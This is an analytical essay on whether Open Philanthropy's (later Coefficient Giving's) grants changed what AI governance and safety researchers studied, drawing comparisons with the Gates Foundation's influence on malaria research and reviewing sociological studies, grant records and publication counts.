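Muehlhauser stated in December 2020 that Open Philanthropy would fund work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, whatever the researchers' motives. It would often avoid goals that might prove harmful, because that uncertainty could put a grant's expected value below its funding threshold. In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that Open Philanthropy was still working out the threshold for its longtermist grants, so applicants had no figure to aim for.

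The two parts exclude different work. A criminologist's proposal to measure how often face-matching software leads police to arrest the wrong person would probably fail because it has little to do with transformative AI, though hardly anyone would object to fewer wrongful arrests. A draft law on licensing AI developers bears directly on transformative AI, but in 2020 it could have failed because Muehlhauser's team did not know whether tighter regulation would help. A study of chip supply chains passes both parts easily, since better information seldom does harm. The rule therefore favoured gathering information over proposing policy.

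Some work on present harms could also have qualified for funding. Muehlhauser wanted better ways to be confident that advanced AI systems will behave as intended. A team that audits hiring software might have got money for a technique that would carry over to much more capable systems, but not for running the audits. Nobody would have told the team to stop working on hiring software, but the funded part of its work would have grown.

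If reviewers who did not know Open Philanthropy's priorities rated its rejected proposals as highly as the successful ones, that would show it was selecting by topic rather than quality. Whether this selection narrowed the field depends on what the rejected applicants did next. If another foundation paid for the criminologist's study, Open Philanthropy only changed who funded it.

### From a rule to a list

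Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, was much more specific than the 2020 rule. Applicants could choose from six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as tests of AI models and controls on computing power
- government policy, in enough detail for officials to debate and implement it
- policies that leading AI companies could adopt or that governments could require of them
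- international agreements and cooperation between states
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis of how an AI catastrophe might come about and how soon

In 2020 Muehlhauser's team had no concrete list of goals it thought worth pursuing, because its expectations were still changing too much. By the time of the call, Coefficient was willing to pay people to draft policies. It seems to have become less doubtful that rules would help, or at least to have found some rules it doubted less.

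Its test of relevance became stricter. In 2020, work on immediate problems needed a "decent chance" of improving how transformative AI turned out, while the 2026 call excluded anything without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. An ingenious study of bias in hiring software might have barely qualified under the 2020 wording, but would have been much less likely to qualify under the 2026 wording.

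The six subjects largely settled the questions, but applicants could disagree with Coefficient about the answers. It invited research arguing that a current policy proposal would be unworkable or unwise, and expected many strong applicants to hold views very different from its staff's. It also wrote that familiarity with its general outlook would probably improve an applicant's chances. The mention of liability and antitrust counts against the suspicion that ties to OpenAI and Anthropic kept grantees away from topics that could cost the companies money. However, an antitrust paper could also argue that the law should let companies cooperate more on safety.

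Coefficient's funding terms also suited subjects that already had institutes. It usually wanted to begin with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and for research it preferred experienced leaders at established institutions. A lone scholar with a new question would have started at a disadvantage.

If the call changed what people studied, some proposals on the six subjects should have come from researchers who had never written about them. Coefficient could check this by reading applicants' earlier publications. If nearly all of them had worked on their subject for years, the call attracted researchers without changing what they studied. Coefficient has since decided to spend more staff time looking for important gaps itself, so its staff will probably choose more of the topics.

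### The price of a new subject

The best measure of how strongly such calls influence scientists comes from medical research. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, lets scientists propose their own topics but also sets money aside for targeted calls. In one sample of 34,437 applications, about 14 percent answered a targeted call. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the agency's records to work out how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction.

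Myers compared the terms in funding calls with those in scientists' earlier publications to measure how closely they matched, across more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of entering a given call. More money raised that chance, but a close match raised it far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

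Myers found that scientists valued a project one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change of direction. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, testing a vaccine against the monkey form of HIV is roughly one standard deviation further from that work than testing a dengue vaccine in the same species.

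Getting researchers to change subject is probably less expensive in AI governance than in biomedicine. Biomedical scientists often own pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, while a policy scholar who changes subject has to replace only knowledge and contacts. If the expense were the same, Open Philanthropy could not have afforded to draw many established researchers away from near-term harms.

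Suppose that getting a policy scholar to change direction slightly takes a tenth of Myers's figure, or $100,000 a year. The $8.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave mainly for long-term governance before 2023, excluding CSET, would then have covered 85 researcher-years, or 17 people for five years, with nothing left for anything else. Seventeen people would have been a lot in a field as small as this one was, but hardly any funder would spend its money that way when it could hire newcomers.

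The changes may not last, either. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, summarised an early draft of Myers's paper as finding that many researchers returned to their main interests once the grant ended. That account is second-hand, but it fits with the high cost of switching.

NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls largely to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Coefficient also wants to fill gaps, but only those it thinks may be critical to getting through the arrival of transformative AI. It would not count a question about AI in schools as a gap, even if nobody were working on it.

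### Who enters and who stays

People choosing a first job have little past work to give up, so a fellowship can affect a field for less money than a grant to a professor. Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship accepted people who did not yet know much about policymaking. In his 2021 post, which gave his personal views, Muehlhauser suggested that longtermists help increase the number of like-minded people with the skills for AI governance, partly by promoting longtermism to key audiences. He noted that building credibility over a career might also lead to jobs with the power to hire.

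Members of most movements would like more colleagues who agree with them, and the same post says that most of his governance grants had supported people who were not longtermists. But a fellowship can change a field's interests without changing any fellow's mind, by choosing among applicants whose interests already differ. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place can detect this. If the two groups wanted to study different things when they applied, the programme selected for those interests. If they started out alike and the fellows later moved toward catastrophic risk, the programme changed them.

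The mix of research also depends on who manages to stay in the field. Suppose there are 100 researchers, 20 of whom study transformative AI, and everyone's job comes up for renewal twice. Each time, 90 percent of the people working on transformative AI stay, but only 45 percent of the others do. After two rounds, 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2 of the first group remain, and 80 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 16.2 of the second. The share working on transformative AI has risen from 20 to 50 percent, even though nobody has changed their views or their subject.

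Sixty newcomers to transformative AI, with nobody leaving, would produce the same share by addition alone.

| Case | Transformative AI | Other subjects | Share on transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Two rounds, with 90% and 45% staying | 16.2 | 16.2 | 50% |
| Nobody leaves and 60 newcomers join | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Two rounds, with 45% of everyone staying | 4.05 | 16.2 | 20% |

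The last row assumes that only 45 percent of researchers on other subjects would have stayed even without the funder, because jobs in the field were scarce. In that case, the funder kept about 12 people working on transformative AI and took nobody away from the other subjects. To call the fall from 80 to 16.2 displacement by the funder, a critic would also have to know that its money lowered the other group's chances, for example because universities began to hire people who could win its grants.

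Judging by the early Horizon fellows, a 90 percent retention rate is believable for people with good support. Less is known about people who left the field after working on near-term harms, and their reasons for leaving would matter more than how many people stayed.

### Kochi's memo

Malaria researchers were arguing about a dominant philanthropist long before AI governance had one. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained in a memo to its director general, Margaret Chan, about the Gates Foundation's growing power over research. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008) reported the memo in the New York Times in February 2008. The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, whereas worldwide spending in the late 1990s was as low as $84 million a year.

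Kochi accepted that the money was crucial, but he complained that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group. Each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he said, so it was getting harder to find independent reviewers for research proposals. He also thought the foundation was pushing the WHO to recommend treatments that its own grantees had studied.

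His example was a plan to give babies an old malaria drug, Fansidar, at their vaccination visits. Early studies found about 25 percent fewer cases of malaria, but each dose protected a baby for only a month. The drug could also cause rare but deadly reactions, and resistance to it was spreading. Kochi wrote that when the WHO objected, the foundation and scientists it funded responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

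Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, denied that it second-guessed its scientists or held them captive, and said, "We encourage a lot of external review." A WHO spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO policy also included scientists without Gates money. McNeil describes Kochi as openly undiplomatic and reports that Kochi had lost an earlier job running the WHO's tuberculosis work partly because he offended donors.

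The replies do not fully answer Kochi's complaint that the outside reviewers were themselves likely to have Gates grants. If he was right, encouraging more review does not help. Someone could have settled the matter by counting how many reviewers of each proposal had such grants. His Fansidar example is specific enough to check, unlike most accounts of pressure in AI governance, but it concerns which treatment to recommend, so it isn't evidence that scientists gave up other questions.

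Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, came closer to describing self-censorship. He told McNeil that Gates-funded policy groups were cowed into "stomach-churning group think", and that scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, more than the foundation. Rabinovich declined to respond, and Yamada called the description "unfortunate and inaccurate". The scholars who urged Cremer and Kemp not to publish had also worried about how funders would react.

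Such fear changes which questions get studied if researchers drop ideas before writing proposals. An anonymous survey could ask them which questions they think matter most and which they have recently asked a funder to support. A wide gap between the two lists would suggest self-censorship, especially if the gap was much narrower among those with secure university jobs. Some gap would be normal, because researchers also leave out questions they can't see how to answer.

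### Go-betweens and followers

A laboratory may take up a funder's priorities without ever dealing with the funder. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that the Gates Foundation gave $156 million to the PATH Malaria Vaccine Initiative, a nonprofit that pays other groups to develop vaccines. The initiative's staff would have decided on scientists' applications, but the grant was for developing vaccines that could help eliminate malaria, the foundation's goal.

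In AI governance, the Long-Term Future Fund, which got much of its income from Open Philanthropy, was in a similar position. People can also be go-betweens. In 2021 Muehlhauser suggested that newcomers to strategic research might take on narrow questions that a more experienced person worried about existential risk had picked out as useful, "even if you don't have the full context as to why". This is ordinary advice to a junior researcher, but it also means that an insider can choose the question even when an outsider chooses the methods and reaches an independent answer.

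Good Ventures stopped funding research on digital minds in 2024 and became willing to fund it again in October 2025. This gap was a rare chance to test whether intermediary organisations pass on a funder's priorities. Those that took Good Ventures' money but could also draw on other donors were free to keep supporting the subject in the meantime. If many dropped it anyway, they were passing on Good Ventures' priorities, but if they kept funding it or replaced the lost grants, they had priorities of their own.

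Other donors may also follow a funder's lead. In October 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called on malaria researchers to aim for eradication, a goal the field had set aside for nearly four decades. Cheney (2016), in *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*, credits Melinda Gates's words with helping to start an industry-wide shift toward ending the disease. The foundation also assembled a group of scientists to write a research plan for eradication, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*.

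The new goal changed which results looked good. The leading vaccine candidate, RTS,S, nearly halved the number of symptomatic cases in young children but cut infections by only 30 percent. A director at the vaccine initiative said the vaccine would probably save many lives, but he did not think it was strong enough to help eliminate malaria. Some researchers turned instead to vaccines that block transmission. A vaccinated person could still fall ill, but mosquitoes that bit them would not pick up the parasite. Robert Sauerwein, who was developing one, said the Gateses' announcement "totally changed the whole field".

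In AI governance, donors can follow Open Philanthropy more directly, by paying for grants that its staff recommend. Applicants to the 2026 call could let Coefficient share their proposals with other donors. This gives applicants more chances of funding, but one organisation's staff still decide which proposals those donors see. Anyone counting donors would overestimate how many independent judgements lay behind the grants.

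The timing of grants would help distinguish donors who follow the largest funder from those who reached the same view independently. Followers should enter a subject after the largest funder does, while independent donors should sometimes enter first, as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did with some technical safety research. Grants made at the same time would prove little, because new evidence may have persuaded all the donors at once.

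### Added money in malaria

The eradication goal was influential, but it came with a lot of new money. Zofou, Nyasa and colleagues (2014), in *Control of malaria and other vector-borne protozoan diseases in the tropics*, put worldwide spending on malaria research at $121 million in 1993 and $612 million in 2009. The Gates Foundation gave 30 percent of the 2009 total and the NIH 19 percent. Other funders had not withdrawn to let the foundation pay, since the 2009 total without its share was about $428 million, still three and a half times everything spent in 1993.

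Work on the older goal also continued. RTS,S entered its final stage of trials in Africa in May 2009, a year and a half after the call for eradication, and went on to enrol 15,461 infants and young children. For vaccines, at least, the new goal seems mostly to have added to existing work. The totals cannot show whether work on other approaches, such as better treatment for people already ill, would have grown faster if the foundation had chosen a different goal.

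Malaria researchers had several large funders to choose from, and they still do. According to Wanyoike (2025), *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally*, the NIH provided 27 percent of 2024 spending, industry 25 percent and the Gates Foundation 24 percent. A scientist whose idea did not interest the foundation could try the NIH. The Gates Foundation, which Kochi worried about, gave less than a third of malaria research funding in 2009, while Open Philanthropy supplied between half and 95 percent of the funding for long-term AI governance before 2023.

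Research on neglected diseases as a whole is more concentrated. In Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, Nick Chapman, a researcher at the group that ran the G-FINDER survey, said that two donors had provided two-thirds of the money over ten years and that people needed to ask how this had affected the research. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the Gates Foundation's share of philanthropic funding at 83 percent in 2023, which is well within the range for Open Philanthropy. The survey itself depends on large donors. Impact Global Health (2025) thanks the Gates Foundation for paying for it and Open Philanthropy for core funding.

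Even at a record low in 2023, governments provided 63 percent of the money for neglected-disease research. Before 2023, researchers on long-term AI governance had no comparably large public agency to apply to, so a rejection from Open Philanthropy was more likely to end a project than one from the Gates Foundation.

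## What sociologists and journalists found about how the field was built

Sociologists and reporters outside the AI safety community have studied how people join it and how its members decide what to believe. The most detailed academic study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang). It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. The study covers technical research as well as policy, so its subject is wider than AI governance.

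An epistemic community is a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one such community. A notice for Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the four activities they analysed:

- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers meet members and learn which jobs the community values
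- forecasting, which gives members shared numbers to argue about, such as the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster
- research papers, which members often post on forums without peer review and quickly build on
- prize competitions, in which a donor picks the question and pays for the best answers

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said her team began with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's short-lived grantmaker, to see who did AI safety work. They also looked at the careers site 80,000 Hours, and in a related project they asked people working on alignment what they did every day. Starting from a donor's grants is a good way to find out what the recipients have in common, but it leaves out people with the same interests and no grant, so it is a poor way to find out what the money changed.

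### How people came in

Ahmed noticed that most people in the community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They had read a small set of books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. 80,000 Hours then pointed them to jobs, which it sorted by cause using much the same criteria as Open Philanthropy.

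These backgrounds fit the view that funding added researchers better than the view that it drew them away from other work, since few physics graduates were about to start a career auditing hiring software. But computer scientists also do that work, and some of the recruits might have chosen it. Ahmed did not describe the careers they gave up.

*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), by the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku, describes the same process at Stanford. In 2018 Paul Edwards and Steve Luby developed a class there on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found some more worried that AI might become as smart as humans and destroy them. These students' interest came before the campus groups that Open Philanthropy later supported, but Open Philanthropy may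 already have influenced it, because the organisation had been funding AI work since 2015.

Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research and sponsors a student group. By mid-2023, about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety groups, many led by Open Philanthropy fellows. Tiku reported that the fellowship paid undergraduates as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses, and that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent".

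Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the half billion was roughly its total AI spending over eight years, and that less than 5 percent of it had gone to student activities. They said the $80,000 was for someone organising full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants were much smaller. They described one American group's budget of about $7,500 a year, for food, books, software and a retreat, as typical.

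The correction makes the programme look modest, but it also shows how little money this kind of influence takes. At $7,500 each, $1 million a year would cover the running costs of more than 130 groups, excluding organisers' pay. A funder could reach students at most leading universities for less than a tenth of what CSET, the Georgetown think tank, received a year on average from its launch grant.

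Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organise the Stanford group, wrote in a blog post that he would start with a broad group of students and "funnel" the most promising ones onward. Because some people considered the field sketchy, the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This is direct evidence that one organiser chose people partly by outlook. The plan was Mukobi's own, and nothing in the story suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for it.

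Mukobi had cared most about animal welfare and meat alternatives until he joined Stanford's effective altruism club and watched AI improve. If his new interest displaced anything, it was work on farm animals rather than work on biased algorithms. One student can't represent the hundred who had completed the group's courses by then, but a reporter could have learned a good deal about displacement by asking each of them what they had cared about before.

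Tiku's story and Ahmed's study are not independent evidence, because Ahmed said on Overthink that her team's work had partly inspired the story, and Tiku quotes her in it. Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation that October covered a later stage, after Open Philanthropy's fellows had reached Washington.

### Professors and disclosure

Money also reached people who already had careers. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that the FTX Future Fund had sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. Some saw the money as just another grant and did not look into the donor's aims.

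This is the closest these studies come to showing that money changed what an established researcher studied. But Ahmed does not report what the professors would have studied with a grant from somebody else, and they may have used the semester without teaching for work they already wanted to do.

Ahmed also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to omit or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. Mukobi's email advertising a seminar on AI safety warned of human extinction but mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. Such omissions can be innocent, since many people in the field don't consider themselves effective altruists, and Bankman-Fried's fall later gave even sincere members a reason to avoid the label.

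Still, the habit makes it harder to count the movement's members. Muehlhauser's claim that most of his governance grantees were not longtermists relied on what he happened to know about them. If some applicants kept quiet about their views, he would have undercounted the sympathisers, and an outsider working from public profiles would miss even more of them.

### How much they agreed

Most of the people Ahmed interviewed struck her as "very earnest". Not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. For years she had met people wearing the movement's branded clothes who told her they didn't agree with all its ideas but liked the community.

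For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean and his colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, interviewed 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong, and reached a similar result. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI system taking power against human wishes, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion in the field, and an insider may notice disagreements that look minor to a sociologist. Even so, both sets of interviews suggest that members had friends, books and forums in common more than a doctrine.

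Studies of published texts tend to make the community look more uniform. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how people worried about existential risk, people who want faster progress, and critics of the industry write about AI's future. It analyses one text from each camp, with MIRI representing the first and Timnit Gebru's institute the third, and describes the result as a snapshot. A founding manifesto is a good source for how a camp frames the problem, but it will usually leave out the members who disagree, and it can't show whether a donor caused anyone to adopt the framing.

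### A closed circle

Transformer published its account of AI safety's insularity shortly after its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving. In the article, a grantee publicly criticises its funder's circle, and much of the evidence comes from people inside that circle. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues. The three usual answers were that they didn't know how to write such papers, that they were too busy, and that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

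Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring this way narrows a field even when no funder decides to narrow it, although the effect is larger when one funder pays for most of the jobs.

Universities had also kept their distance. Krueger said that until recently most academics considered this research "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter. Federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. Some of the insularity therefore arose because nobody else would hire or fund these researchers, which supports the defenders' claim that the field was empty when Open Philanthropy arrived. The field has since become more popular, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors,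 rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

Edwards told Tiku that forum comments worked as a kind of peer review, but described the result as an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". To measure how often outsiders check alignment work, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not code a matching set of ordinary AI papers, so the pilot can't show whether alignment researchers do worse than other AI researchers.

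Some of the critics' papers also received sympathetic review. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that they had looked for papers about power in AI that were having trouble finding a publisher. Earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative about the community or too general. Burrell and Metcalf set out to provide a "supportive" review process, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Alignment researchers could defend their forums similarly, by saying that mainstream reviewers were hostile to the subject. Sympathetic review doesn't make either group's conclusions wrong, but both groups faced less hostile scrutiny than journal publication usually implies.

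All this makes Transformer's worry about a few dominant ideas believable, but the article doesn't include the count of topics needed to show that research concentrates on them.

### What the money did

Ahmed said on Overthink that the community would not have shot to public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. Earlier in the same conversation, she had attributed the surge of worry about AI mainly to the release of ChatGPT. Both probably mattered, but her interviews cannot show how much each contributed.

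FTX's collapse was nearly a test of whether the community could do without a large donor. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would still matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead, so it clearly didn't depend on Bankman-Fried. But ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX went bankrupt, and Open Philanthropy was still paying for much of the field, so the collapse didn't show what would happen without a large donor.

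Campos and Schiff, who reviewed the literature and did no interviews, make the strongest claims about the influence of money. They write that it is difficult to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's funding, which let it express its preferences and ideology "through numerous channels", including training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. They put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023.

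Campos and Schiff's own history complicates the argument, because MIRI and FHI wrote most of the early influential work years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. Researchers still use concepts that the two institutes emphasised. Around 2015, influence moved toward a less pessimistic group that included Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. On this account, Open Philanthropy did not invent the field's central ideas, but it probably helped one version of them prevail. Campos and Schiff say that historical research, interviews and political science are still needed.

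Some changes in research had little to do with any donor's preferences. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in February 2025 that foundations had lost ground to companies as AI became more expensive. OpenAI spent $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million on a later model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit with an annual budget under $3 million, gave up building the largest open models because others had far more money. It now studies how AI systems make decisions, maintains training data and works on policy. Its backers included Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network and two AI companies, so it did not depend on one donor when it changed direction.

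The Chronicle also reported that Omidyar, which had helped fund AI ethics research, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated goal of maintaining the company's ethical commitments. More donors might have given the field more variety but still left it with financial ties to the same companies.

Companies can also narrow research directly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he said. This is first-hand testimony that people avoided topics because of their employer. Similar testimony about Open Philanthropy is scarce. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise attributes some neglected topics to companies' business incentives.

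### What would have been studied otherwise

Metcalf came closest to claiming that the money displaced other work. He told Hendrix that nonprofits tied to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?" The figure is plausible, given what Good Ventures gave the Horizon Institute in 2023. But Metcalf also said that most work on AI was already practical and grounded, and that it lacked the money, attention and coherence of the other side. If he is right, research on other questions continued, but the researchers had a harder time being heard.

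Ahmed and colleagues did not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in any depth, because they wanted to describe one community well. That is reasonable for a study of culture, but it means they could not have seen an ethics researcher lose a post, or a student drop a thesis on surveillance, outside the group they were watching.

Later writers have sometimes cited the study in support of stronger claims than Ahmed and colleagues made. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it as evidence of a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking". Ahmed and colleagues made a weaker claim, that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensured their continued input into the debate. Anyone making the stronger claim also has to account for *Whose Safety?* (2026), which found catastrophic risks almost absent from peer-reviewed safety papers.

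Researchers could look for displacement by comparing universities where student organisers won Open Philanthropy's support with those where organisers applied without success, just as they could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the two sets of universities had similar numbers of students working on bias and surveillance beforehand, and the number later fell only where a safety group got funding, the group probably drew students away. Open Philanthropy would have to release the names of the unsuccessful applicants, or let someone trustworthy see them, because the public record mostly shows the winners.

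## What grant records and publications can show

To find out whether Open Philanthropy's money changed what people studied, a researcher would need to know who received it and when, what those people published before and after, and what others in the field published at the time. Much of this is public, but no published study seems to have combined it for AI governance. The large studies of AI papers either ignore funding or group Open Philanthropy with Google or the government.

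### Who paid whom

Open Philanthropy's own list of grants is the obvious starting point. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its public databases include the "vast majority" of its grants, and most appear within a few months. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explained that some grantees work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. The list is therefore more likely to omit a grant to a lobbying group than one for a university study, and it probably understates spending on advocacy.

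The list also became less useful for tracing individuals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy generally stopped naming people who received personal grants, and it removed some names from older entries. This protects the privacy of a student with a scholarship, but outsiders can no longer check what the student went on to write. Some entries combine several grants, and Coefficient stopped writing summary pages for most new grants in mid-2025.

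Tax records cover grants that never appear on a funder's website. American nonprofits, apart from churches, report the grants they make on Form 990, a tax return. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) analysed 3.6 million of these returns from 685,397 organisations, covering 2010 to 2019. They found 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, involving organisations that fund or carry out research.

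A tax return shows which organisation received the money but seldom what it studied. Shekhtman and colleagues found that donors earmarked only 30 to 40 percent of their gifts to universities for research. Their study covers American institutions, so it leaves out Oxford, where FHI and GovAI began. A donor-advised fund also hides the original donor, as with Horizon's largest gifts in 2024. Inside Philanthropy describes a similar problem with billionaires such as MacKenzie Scott, who has an excellent public database, but outsiders can't check whether it is complete because of the channels she gives through.

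Shekhtman and colleagues' tax data are more useful for judging whether a funder's behaviour is unusual. In those data, 69 percent of grant relationships continued the following year, as did nearly 90 percent of those that had lasted seven years. Two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. Open Philanthropy's repeated grants to the same few institutes, and its overlap with Jaan Tallinn's fund, are therefore ordinary for philanthropy and not in themselves evidence that one donor follows another.

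Funding acknowledgements in papers are another source of evidence, but many papers have none. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, used a language model to extract funders' names from 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models, the large AI models that other people build on. About 44 percent of the papers had no funding section or acknowledgement. Only 2.6 percent had private funding alone, and "private" covered companies such as Google and NVIDIA as well as foundations and Open Philanthropy.

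Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company money in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. They counted a funder as a company if it was neither public nor nonprofit, so their method doesn't separate foundation grants from government grants. They describe their count of company-funded papers as a lower bound, and 53 percent of the machine-learning papers they examined for 2018 to 2022 named no funder.

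A published list names every funder extracted from a set of AI conference papers, so someone could search it for Open Philanthropy. The search would have to include Good Ventures, and it would still miss a researcher at GovAI who thanked only GovAI. AI conference papers also leave out most governance research, which often appears in think-tank reports.

### What one reader found in the grant list

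In October 2024 the LessWrong user 22tom downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants and sorted those for reducing risks from advanced AI into policy and other work. The results are in *Brief Analysis Of Op Technical Ai Safety Funding*, Longterm Wiki's copy of the user's post. The user broke down only the non-policy grants by research topic, so the analysis does not show which governance questions the funder favoured.

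It does show how quickly the funder's technical priorities changed. Of $28 million in technical safety grants listed for 2024, 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Spending on everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the user projected $10.8 million for 2024.

Most of the evaluation money came through a single request for proposals, which therefore changed the mix of a year's technical grants. The recipients may already have been building evaluations, however.

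The fall was probably smaller than it looks. The year had two months left, and Open Philanthropy had not yet listed every grant it had approved. It also paid for training and recruiting safety researchers under a separate programme, which the user's filter missed. The user classified most grants from their names alone and expected some errors.

Grant titles would be even less help in classifying the governance grants. Of the $110.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave mainly for AI governance before 2023, about 95 percent went to CSET and GovAI to launch them, support them or pay for research and training in general, so sorting by title would leave nearly all the money unclassified.

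Reading grant descriptions instead of titles would help a little. *How a few foundations shape academic culture*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, searched grants for about 160 keywords such as "equity" and "social justice". It found progressive topics in 27.8 percent of grants for the humanities and social sciences and 3.4 percent of those for science and engineering, but these figures depend heavily on who chose the keywords.

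Open Philanthropy's communications team drafted its grant descriptions, and grantees did not always see them before publication. The descriptions are good evidence of how the funder wanted to present a grant, but weaker evidence of what the researchers did with it.

### Counting papers without the funders

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far AI safety and AI ethics research have diverged. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test, keyword matching alone misclassified 41 percent of unrelated papers as safety research and 56 percent as ethics research, so they used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 papers.

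The two literatures were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers using only safety terms and 2,959 using only ethics terms. Another 609 used both. This balance depends on the choice of conferences, so it is limited evidence against the worry that safety had swamped ethics. Two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, and they supplied 1,349 papers. If nearly all of those were ethics papers, leaving the two conferences out would cut the ethics total to about 1,600.

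Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one side. Yet among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had worked on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller's figures for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent) imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. That makes 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 percent, which matches the overall figure without counting a third group. They therefore seem to have either left out the authors who worked on both subjects or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the 83.1 percent figure obscures many of these authors.

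Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. It is the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. That share was 23.6 percent within safety, 16.9 percent for pairs with one author from each field, and 15.0 percent within ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a random safety researcher than to a random ethics researcher.

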